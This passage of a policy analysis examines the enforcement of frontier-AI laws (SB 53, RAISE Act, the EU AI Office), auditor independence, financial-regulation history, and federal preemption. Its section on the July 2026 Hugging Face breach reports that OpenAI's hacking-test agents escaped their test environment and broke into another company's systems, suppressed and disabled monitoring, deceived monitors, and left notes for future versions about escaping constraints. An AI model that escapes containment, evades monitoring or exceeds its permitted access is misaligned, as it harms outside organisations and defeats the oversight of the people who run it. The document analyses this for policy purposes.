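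California followed in September 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405. In the form Senator Jerry McNerney proposed in 2025, SB 813 had the state approve private organisations that would set standards and certify developers who met them. A certified developer would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over injuries or damage. That defence gives developers a reason to volunteer, and the private organisations could employ specialists whom the state cannot afford. But developers also have a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and if the certificate is worthless, injured people lose a remedy and get nothing in return. The scheme therefore depends on whether the state can recognise a lax certifier and withdraw its approval.

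The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required anyone carrying out certain AI audits to enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about auditors and accept complaints about their misconduct. A public register would make it easier to notice if a firm never finds faults. But registration would not itself produce more auditors, and few people outside the leading companies know how to test a frontier model well.

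Neither kind of audit puts an outsider inside the company while managers are still deciding. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator at Northgate could notice the same day that the second team had gone home.

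In this respect embedded evaluators could be better informed than any of the public enforcers, but they have no authority of their own. Much depends on whether they may warn the government or the public without the company's permission, and on whether the company can remove them. A developer could make its pledge much more credible by setting out both points in its safety framework. California could then penalise the developer for shutting the evaluators out, at least until the developer amended the framework.

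#### Who pays the auditor

If the developer hires the auditor, as New York's original RAISE Act would have required, the auditor works for the company it is supposed to criticise. Financial auditors have long had this conflict. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services to it. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and Enron collapsed the following year. Congress then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a public board to inspect audit firms, barred them from selling many other services to companies they audit, and required independent directors to choose the auditor, although the company still pays for the audit.

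Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest. Banks that created mortgage securities paid an agency to rate them, and could take their business elsewhere if they expected a poor rating. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A in 2006. The fees were one cause, and another was that the agencies used models that badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once. An AI auditor could likewise overlook a fault to keep a client, or honestly report that an unsafe model is safe because its tests are poor.

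AI evaluators are likely to feel more pressure to please clients than accountants do. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can withstand losing one. There are few large frontier developers, so an evaluator might have only four as clients and would lose a quarter of its clients if it offended Northgate.

There is good evidence that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make them more honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where many factories had to hire private firms to audit their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and remeasured some of the pollution to check their figures. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than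 the others to report falsely that a factory had met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things together, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the payment alone. The repeated measurements may have been essential. Repeating a measurement is easy at a chimney, but two competent teams can test the same AI model and disagree in good faith about what it can do. The design would still transfer quite well to AI. A state could charge every large developer a levy, choose the auditor itself and pay a second team to repeat perhaps a tenth of the tests. New York would need a law requiring audits, but it already has a way to fund public oversight because it charges developers for the cost of its Act.

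Hiring outside auditors reduces the number of experts a government needs, but the government would still need a few to choose the auditors and notice when their work is bad. A government with no experts of its own would probably depend on its auditors as much as it now depends on the developers.

### Which enforcer comes nearest

| Enforcer | Information before harm | Ability to judge safeguards | Action in time |
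|---|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | Subpoenas, which work best once officials know what to ask | Programme of unknown size; no safety standard to apply | Must go to court |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Regular summaries of risk from internal use | Not its task | No power to act |
| New York's DIGIT | Quarterly summaries; could demand frameworks by rule | New staff and a university centre; no safety standard to apply | No power over safety |
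| EU AI Office | Frameworks, Model Reports, binding requests and access to models | More than 40 safety staff, a panel of 60 experts and a general safety duty | Commission can order changes, but developers need no prior approval |

The AI Office comes closest to being able to see and judge what developers do. It can get information before harm occurs, and it has at least some of the staff needed to judge what it receives. It may well be too slow to act on any one release, but this is less of a concern for a developer's general practice. DIGIT could overtake California's officials within a year or two if it hires well and uses its power to demand reports, but it would need new legislation to match the AI Office.

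So far this ranking rests on powers and staff numbers. A framework that the AI Office sent back for revision would be better evidence, depending on why it was sent back. If officials returned Northgate's framework because it lacked a section heading, that would show only that somebody had read it. If they objected that neither testing team included a biologist, and Northgate repeated the test with two biologists and found a dangerous fault, that would show that the officials could judge a safeguard better than the company had. If they objected before the release, they would also have acted in time.

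The public might never hear of such a case, because signatories send their full frameworks to the AI Office in confidence. Without revealing any secrets, the office could publish each year how many frameworks it had questioned, how many developers had changed a safeguard as a result, and how many of those changes came before a release. It could also repeat a sample of developers' own tests, as the researchers in Gujarat did with the pollution readings, and publish how often its results differed from theirs. If the office questioned nothing for two years while developers released dozens of models, it would be more likely that its staff could not find the faults than that there were none.

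## The Hugging Face breach and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The first serious test of these laws began in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack. According to KQED, the company had switched off the filters that stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a closed test environment. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, after inferring that it might hold the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

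California alleges that about 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it without help, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own tests until days after it had ended. It announced the link on 21 July.

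### Why SB 53 did not require a report

California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and the breach apparently caused none of these.

Another reason KQED gave was that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that. It applies only to the remaining kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert its controls, and only when the test was designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so if the models deceived OpenAI to escape, the exclusion would probably not have excused the company from reporting.

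It is less clear that the models deceived anyone. Getting through a flaw in a barrier is more like picking a lock than lying to a guard. The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The officials' conclusion is therefore defensible, but it depends on facts about the models' behaviour that OpenAI knew far better than the officials did.

The state has since made allegations that fit the deception category better. According to the Associated Press, Attorney General Rob Bonta said that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". He also pointed to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If this happened in ordinary internal use, the exclusion for tests would not apply, and OpenAI may have had to report it within 15 days. Individual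 reports are not public, so OpenAI may have done so.

The lack of a report on the Hugging Face breach did the public little harm, since both companies announced it within days of each other. The narrow definition matters more for incidents that nobody announces. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's November complaint. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. In one case, in June, OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites, and the press reported it only in September.

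OpenAI counted those 80 cases itself, and some may have been trivial. But if developers had been required to report every loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt, California would have had a record of the cases as they occurred, and officials might have seen a pattern before July. Legislators could keep the number of reports manageable by limiting the duty to cases where a model reaches another organisation's computers without permission.

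Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong but did not consider the work finished.

### Whether OpenAI broke its own framework

A developer may break its framework in an incident that it does not have to report. Suppose Northgate, the imaginary developer, promises in its framework that an engineer will watch every test of a model's hacking ability. One weekend a test runs with nobody watching, and the model breaks into a university's computers but does no damage. Northgate does not have to report this under SB 53, but it has broken its framework, and the Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million.

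Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Whether that would breach SB 53 depends on whether those policies were in OpenAI's published framework, because the law makes a developer comply with that framework, not with every instruction it gives its staff. If Northgate's framework promised only "appropriate monitoring" and the rule about the engineer appeared in a staff manual, leaving the desk empty would breach the manual but perhaps not the law.

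According to NPR, OpenAI has admitted that before the attack it did not monitor its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important. This is good evidence of carelessness, but it does not show which clause, if any, OpenAI broke. The company's Preparedness Framework does require safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability, the clause at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI could argue again that the clause applies only to models with long-range autonomy, but hundreds of agents worked together for more than two days, so it would be much harder to deny that these models had it. OpenAI could also argue that a test is not a deployment. That is a somewhat plausible reading of the word, but it would exempt tests in which OpenAI deliberately removes a model's other protections.

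Whatever that clause means, SB 53 required OpenAI to address the risks of internal use somewhere in its framework. California has not publicly accused OpenAI of failing to do so.

### The official response

The first formal demand came on 3 August, when the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Neither California nor New York was among them. The attorneys general said that OpenAI might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told the company to preserve 11 categories of material, including records of earlier intrusions by its models and any recommendations for better safeguards during tests. They also demanded that OpenAI protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful activity.

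The attorneys general relied on press reports and on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had published, because they had little else. They listed several earlier warnings, such as notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself about escaping OpenAI's constraints. The demand to preserve records had some force, because a court can penalise a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit. The letter's other main request was that OpenAI stop running tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show that it could run them safely, but OpenAI did not have to comply. A long halt would also have had a drawback, because a developer cannot know how dangerous a model is without testing its hacking ability.

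Federal criminal law was hard to apply to the breach. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign government had broken into Hugging Face in the same way, the attack would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and could have led to an indictment. But the Act generally punishes people who intend to gain unauthorised access, and no OpenAI employee is known to have intended this attack.

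#### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

*‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting its models' internet access and spending more computing power on monitoring them. That month OpenAI also asked California to add two duties to SB 53, one on monitoring models during training and evaluation and one on stopping them from circumventing internal security.

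Companies rarely ask for a legal duty that they have just been embarrassed for not meeting. OpenAI was already introducing similar safeguards, so the law would have cost it little extra, and its rivals would have had to pay for the same measures. Both duties also concern prevention, so neither would have required OpenAI to tell the state about an agent that escaped despite the monitoring.

SB 53 is not known to have been amended along these lines. The two AI laws that California added in September, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern outside certifiers and auditors. By 2027, the Department of Technology will start yearly reviews of SB 53 that deal with terms such as "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). These terms determine which companies the law covers,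 not which incidents they must report.

#### California's investigation

Bonta opened an investigation in early September. He already had unusual leverage over OpenAI because he had helped clear its restructuring as a for-profit company in 2025. In return, the company signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item relaying a Politico report. OpenAI presumably cannot change that agreement alone, so it may constrain the company more than a safety framework does. Bonta said he was also watching whether other AI companies complied with state laws on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights, all of which are broader than SB 53.

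Bonta then served OpenAI with a subpoena. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates this to September, while IBTimes UK dates it to October. The dates probably differ because Bonta made the subpoena public on 1 October. Law360's headline, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*, implies that others had already subpoenaed the company.

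Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoena with only publicly available information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it briefed his office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, according to Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. Both accounts could be accurate, since OpenAI could have given the briefings and still withheld the most important documents.

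The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer-protection law, opened an inquiry into the whole industry, but Myrow notes that such inquiries can take years. At least eight other states have sued OpenAI in cases unrelated to the breach, alleging that ChatGPT harmed its users, especially children.

OpenAI probably had to report the breach to the EU's AI Office, although it did not have to report it to California. It has signed the Code of Practice, which requires reports of serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt. The AI Office's requests for information of 29 August reportedly went to the whole industry, so they were not aimed at this incident.

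### The lawsuit of 16 November

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. On the first page of the complaint he cites two laws, the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. He does not cite SB 53 there, and the main press accounts do not mention it as a basis for the suit.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI violated this law by misleading people about how safely it develops and tests its models and by allowing agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. According to Bonta, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped.

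Under California law, a public nuisance is something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as polluted water or a blocked road. The state argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing endangers anyone who depends on a connected computer, and that this danger outweighs the testing's social value. Bonta says businesses and governments should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from OpenAI's experiments.

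The state could still argue that OpenAI broke SB 53 and that this was an "unlawful" business practice, because California courts let plaintiffs use the Unfair Competition Law to sue over violations of other statutes. But it does not need to, and the Unfair Competition Law has several advantages for Bonta. Under that law, he can ask a judge to order changes, which SB 53 does not provide for, and he does not have to prove what an ambiguous clause in a framework meant. SB 53 also exempts misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, while the older law generally does not require proof that a company intended to deceive.

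#### What the state wants

The state asks for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. It wants OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also asks the court to make OpenAI return money it gained through unfair practices, give up the resulting profits and pay penalties. NPR describes the money as damages, a term for compensation paid to victims, but the complaint's title refers to civil penalties and "other equitable relief", not damages.

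The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and the state has named two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two would owe $400,000 together, whereas 80 separate breaches of a framework could cost up to $80 million under SB 53. If the court instead counted each person OpenAI misled as a violation, the penalty for 100,000 customers would be $250 million for each entity. The injunction is probably worth more to the public than any of these sums, since it could change how OpenAI tests its next model.

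#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that every major AI company had found. He added that since the breach, OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions.

NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems hacked into places where they should not have been. Citing those incidents in its defence could backfire on OpenAI, because Bonta has to persuade the court that the attack was foreseeable, and a danger that every major company had identified presumably was. The comparison would help OpenAI more if it could show that its precautions were as good as those of its rivals.

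Four advocacy organisations had already filed a broader case under the same Unfair Competition Law on 12 November, against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns the developer of the Grok models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. SB 53 gives private organisations no right to sue over a framework, so the plaintiffs are using the older law. They may have difficulty keeping the case in court, because a private plaintiff under that law normally has to show that it lost money or property.

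Neither case has a known ruling yet. On 22 November, Bonta repeated in his weekly newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Whether SB 53 failed its first test

One reading is that SB 53 failed and states had to rely on older, general laws. OpenAI's models attacked another company, and SB 53, though written for frontier AI, did not require OpenAI to report the attack. California then investigated under a general power and sued under general statutes. Fifteen other states had made demands under consumer-protection and privacy law three months before California sued.

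This is persuasive on reporting but less so on the duty to follow a framework, because nobody has yet asked a court to apply that duty to the breach. Bonta may have left SB 53 out because he thought OpenAI had complied with it, or because the other laws offered better remedies. Either way, developers have less reason to fear a law if the only official who can enforce it prefers to use others in the most serious case so far.

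The rival reading is that publication worked as intended. A company that has promised nothing is hard to accuse of deception, but OpenAI had given many assurances, and Bonta could compare those about monitoring and secure test environments with what happened in July. On this view, SB 53 could have been useful even without appearing in the complaint, because its purpose is to put developers' promises on record where anyone can use them, including a prosecutor relying on other statutes.

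OpenAI made many of its promises before SB 53 required any. It published its current Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and according to Bonta it had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The deception claim might therefore have been just as strong without SB 53. One could check by listing the statements the state relies on. The law helped to build the case if most of them come from the framework and reports that SB 53 requires, rather than from blog posts and interviews. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on OpenAI's promises.

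SB 53 may matter more from now on. Both November suits use companies' candid statements against them, which gives every developer's lawyers a reason to recommend saying nothing. Without SB 53, a developer could follow that advice and stop publishing, but the law requires large developers to publish a framework on all ten topics, though they can make the text vaguer. The first reading therefore fits events so far better, while the second identifies a real benefit that will become visible only if developers would otherwise have said less.

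### What a judgment could settle

The court may have to decide how definite a safety promise must be before breaking it counts as deception. OpenAI could argue that a phrase such as "robust safeguards" is general praise that no reasonable person would take as a statement of fact. If the court agreed, vague frameworks would be nearly safe from this kind of claim, and developers would have a reason to keep them vague. If the court instead held that the phrase implies at least that somebody is watching the tests, even a loosely worded framework would contain some minimum promise that a developer could be held to.

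The nuisance claim could have wider effects. OpenAI might argue that its agents harmed a few identifiable organisations, not the public, and that the state's feared attacks on power grids and hospitals have not happened. If a court rejected this defence, it would in effect require developers to test their models with reasonable care, regardless of what their frameworks require. That duty would be close to the general safety standard that California lacks and that Governor Newsom vetoed in SB 1047. A judge would be imposing it after an accident, so the objection about hindsight would fully apply.

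OpenAI could also argue that California's legislators decided in SB 53 how far to regulate frontier developers, and that a court should not go further. The state has a fairly good answer, since a law does not permit a break-in just because it does not require the company to report it. But if OpenAI won this point, SB 53 would have given developers more protection from older laws than they had before it passed.

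A judgment probably wouldn't resolve SB 53's ambiguities, including whose reading of an unclear framework counts, unless the state added a claim under that law. But Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, the pretrial stage when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. It could show who at OpenAI knew that agents had escaped before July, and whether anyone compared the tests with the company's framework. An early settlement would probably keep much of that evidence from becoming public, though it could still commit OpenAI to better monitoring under a court's supervision.

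## Competitiveness and the willingness to enforce

California's suit against OpenAI shows that an enforcer will sometimes act against one of the largest companies in its own state. But an enforcer can have all the powers it needs and not use them because its government fears losing business to a rival. Many people think this happened in London before 2007.

### The FSA and London's position

Section 2 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* gave the FSA four objectives and listed seven considerations it had to "have regard" to. One was the "desirability of maintaining the competitive position of the United Kingdom". This duty was weak, because the FSA could consider competitiveness and still adopt an expensive rule. It also applied only to rules, codes, guidance and general policy, so strictly it did not govern a supervisor's decision about a single bank. But the list as a whole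 encouraged restraint. It included the responsibilities of firms' managers, the burden of regulation, innovation and, in two items, competition. None of the seven concerned the harm that too little regulation could cause.

Ministers put more emphasis on competitiveness than the statute did. In a speech in May 2005, Tony Blair, then prime minister, complained that respectable companies saw the FSA as a serious obstacle to their business. Later that year Gordon Brown, the chancellor, promised business leaders "not just a light touch but a limited touch" from regulators. Black writes that principles-based regulation became a way for London to compete with New York for business. In that political climate, by her account, the worst thing the FSA could do was cause London to lose business.

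Turner told MPs in February 2009 that politicians on both sides of the House of Commons had wanted lighter regulation. According to the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* (2009), he said, for example, that if the FSA had tried in 2004 to make mortgage banks lend less, many people, perhaps including many MPs, would have accused it of "preventing the democratisation of home ownership". Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, said the banks would have replied that their risk staff were brighter than the FSA's and that they had made huge profits for almost ten years. They would then have asked the FSA to prove that their risks would end badly, which it could not have done.

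Turner had not run the FSA before the crisis, so he was not excusing his own conduct, but his account shifted some of the blame away from the institution he led. The committee found his account plausible but replied that the FSA was independent by statute and "did not need permission from politicians" to regulate properly. The MPs had an interest in this answer, since Turner was accusing Parliament. Both sides could be right, because the law allowed the FSA to resist political pressure but did nothing to make resistance easier. Turner's mortgage example involves British voters who wanted to borrow, not banks that might leave for New York, so it is better evidence of political pressure in general than of competition between financial centres.

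### Retail firms and wholesale banks

Black's evidence on competition comes from comparing how the FSA supervised two groups of firms. The FSA left the strategies of large banks alone but closely supervised firms that sold to the public, through Treating Customers Fairly. Black attributes the difference partly to international competition, which was not intense for retail customers. Retail firms could not easily move to another country to escape strict supervision, while wholesale business, between financial institutions, could move much more easily. She also points to politics, because retail firms had a long history of mis-selling and their customers were voters.

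The duty to consider Britain's competitive position covered retail and wholesale business alike, so its wording cannot explain why the FSA treated them differently.

But the two kinds of business differed in too many ways for the comparison to show that mobility was the cause. Officials investigating mis-sold pensions could point to angry customers, whereas officials who doubted a bank's funding had only a forecast. Regulators also tend to assume that professional investors can look after themselves. Mobility also fails to explain two cases well. The FSA neglected Northern Rock, which lent to British households and could hardly have taken that business to New York, and in 2005 it fined Citigroup, which could move its trading much more easily. A defender of Black's view could answer that stricter rules on funding would have had to cover every bank, including the mobile ones. The comparison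 is good evidence that the FSA was stricter where politics favoured strictness, but weak evidence that the threat of relocation was the reason.

### The duty's removal and return

In June 2009 Turner said the FSA would give less weight to London's competitiveness, according to a Financial Times report quoted in the Financial Transparency Coalition's *Confessions of the London regulator* (2009). He thought regulators in many countries had worried too much about making their home markets attractive to the industry. A column in The Independent, *Turner's candour will not help him replace Sir Mervyn*, supported his opposition to giving regulators the task of promoting competitiveness, but noted that the Conservatives had wanted this since the FSA's creation. The *Financial Services Act 2012* replaced the section that contained the FSA's duty to consider competitiveness.

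Ten years after the FSA closed, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 restored its competitiveness duty in a stronger form. The Act gave the FSA's two successors a secondary objective on competitiveness and growth, according to the House of Lords' *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective (FSR Committee Report)* (2026). They must try to advance this objective, whereas the FSA only had to consider competitiveness. But for the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, it ranks below the primary objective of keeping firms safe and sound.

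The regulators have taken the new objective seriously. The Financial Conduct Authority's strategy of March 2025 mentions growth 30 times in 22 pages, according to Mondaq's *Overview Of The Year Ahead*. David Bailey said in an April 2026 speech for the PRA, *Building a banking regime for the future*, that the objective had pushed the regulator to learn much more about how its actions affect growth. Three months later, in *The role of research in Prudential Regulation*, he said he could not offer "definitive answers" on the links between financial regulation and growth. Regulators therefore have to promote growth without yet fully understanding how their own work affects it.

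Political pressure has also returned. In May 2026 a cross-party House of Lords committee asked ministers to give regulators political cover where the government wants them to accept more risk, according to Investment Week's *House of Lords demands government clarity regarding regulation and economic growth*. In 2009 regulators who wanted to be stricter had lacked that cover. In an October 2026 letter, included in HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), the chancellor asked the Bank of England committee, which watches for dangers to the whole financial system, to deliver its reforms of bank capital as quickly as possible. The chancellor also welcomed its decision to let lenders offer more mortgages that are large relative to the borrower's income. The committee was to improve access to home ownership "without prejudicing financial stability".

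None of this shows that British supervisors have become lax, and banks entered this period after more than a decade of stricter rules. But ministers are again asking regulators to help people borrow, and Turner's example of why a regulator would have struggled to restrain lending in 2004 was the popularity of home ownership.

### The federal effort to displace state laws

No enforcer of the AI laws is known to have a duty like the FSA's. In the United States, the most direct pressure on state enforcers is the threat of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. A state has less reason to hire specialists for a law that Congress or a court may soon set aside.

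Congress has refused to go that far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the US attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also withheld certain federal broadband grants from states with "onerous" AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what followed. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a proposed statement that some state AI laws are already invalid where they conflict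 with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil rights group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. By the end of November there was still no federal statute, and no court was known to have accepted either the task force's case or the FTC's theory.

Pressure can lead a state to weaken its law even without a court ruling, though. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the Act with one based mainly on giving notice, which EPIC said removed many important safety and testing requirements. The suits may not have caused the change, since local companies had their own objections to the original law. In New York, Governor Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, but only after negotiating a weaker text.

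#### The bill in Congress

The most important federal bill for publish-and-follow laws is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on their June draft, which would have preempted state laws for three years. The act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, though lawyers could argue over whether "new" covers duties already in force. The bill would preserve laws that apply to everyone, so California could presumably still bring a case like its suit against OpenAI.

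In November Trahan proposed a federal "floor", which would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats had just won majorities in both houses of Congress, so the new version has better prospects than it would have had in the summer. A floor would still create disputes. If New York required a report within 72 hours but for fewer kinds of incident than the federal law, somebody would have to decide which law protected people more.

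Technology companies want one set of rules for the whole country. Their trade association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 passed. It estimated that federal preemption of state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would raise tax revenue. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. The complaint that state laws conflict is also weak for frontier safety, because New York copied most of its law's text from California's.

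A more serious difficulty for the states is that some of their defenders would leave catastrophic risk to the federal government. In November the National Governors Association agreed that the federal government should oversee risks of national and international scope, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, took a similar position at a debate on 1 December, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Yet he plans to reintroduce a state bill that would make developers publish safety protocols and report incidents, and he opposes a three-year preemption because three years is "a lifetime in AI". His positions are consistent if states should act until Congress does. If Congress displaced the state laws without replacing them,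 no one would be responsible for overseeing catastrophic risk.

### Other reasons to hold back

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court can enforce the accord, but it could still help the states, because a company that advertised its compliance while ignoring its auditor might break state laws against deception.

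The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the main group of duties now starts in December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and another in August 2028. The delay suggests that the EU will relax its timetable when businesses complain about the burden, although unfinished technical standards were another reason for it. The Commission's powers over the most capable models still began on schedule in August 2026. The EU also has less to lose than California if it antagonises a developer, since most frontier developers employ most of their staff outside the EU, but European businesses would suffer if a developer withheld its best models from them.

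The usual argument in Washington for regulatory restraint is rivalry with China. If American developers slow down and Chinese ones do not, the argument goes, China will gain the economic and military advantages of the best models, and the world will be no safer. This is a substantial objection to a long pause in development, but a much weaker one to SB 53, which makes a developer do what it has already promised. Northgate, the imaginary developer, would lose perhaps two weeks if it had to finish the 110 hours of testing that its second team skipped.

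American policy has also not put the rivalry with China above all other interests. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Supporters argue that such sales keep China dependent on American technology. But if the government can make exceptions for a chipmaker's sales, it could also make room for a safety test.

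#### California's revenue

California has a financial interest in AI. Its companies attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times. Half of that money was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The investment helped the state turn a budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus.

Suppose Northgate employs 2,000 people in San Francisco, who earn an average of $1 million a year including shares and pay a tenth of that in state income tax. California collects $200 million a year from them. Suppose also that suing Northgate would create a 1 percent chance of the company moving them all to Texas. The expected loss would be $2 million a year, twice the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, so an official who thought only about revenue would not sue.

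Relocation threatens California's revenue more than its legal authority. A bank that moved its trading from London to New York could take that business out of the FSA's reach, but Northgate would probably still have to comply with SB 53 if it moved to Texas and kept offering its model to Californians. Its duties in New York and the EU would not change. California's Attorney General is elected and does not write the budget, so he can act against a company even if the governor wants to keep its tax revenue.

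### Evidence that enforcers will act

California sued OpenAI even though the company and one rival account for half of that investment, which is the strongest evidence against the fear that enforcement will be timid. In August, 15 attorneys general from elsewhere wrote to OpenAI, led by Iowa's Republican attorney general, so not everyone in the president's party shared his preference for restraint.

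Voters now seem to want more regulation of AI. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of respondents said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined two issues, so some of them may have been worried about electricity bills or local building. Congress has a new bipartisan caucus on AI safety and innovation, with more than two dozen members. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants incident reports to be compulsory and the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

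AI thus has features of both of the FSA's markets. Developers compete internationally, as wholesale banks did, but the public also feels directly affected, as it did by the mis-selling of pensions. If Black's political explanation is right, public concern could make enforcers strict despite international competition.

Several developers have also asked for stricter rules or a slower pace. On 9 September OpenAI called for compulsory national safety regulation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that companies coordinate on the pace of progress and that governments cooperate globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. These statements make it harder for a politician to claim that enforcement would destroy the industry, but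 they do not show that a developer will welcome enforcement against itself. OpenAI, for example, is contesting California's suit. A national law could also benefit developers because it might replace stricter state laws.

### Whether willingness lasts

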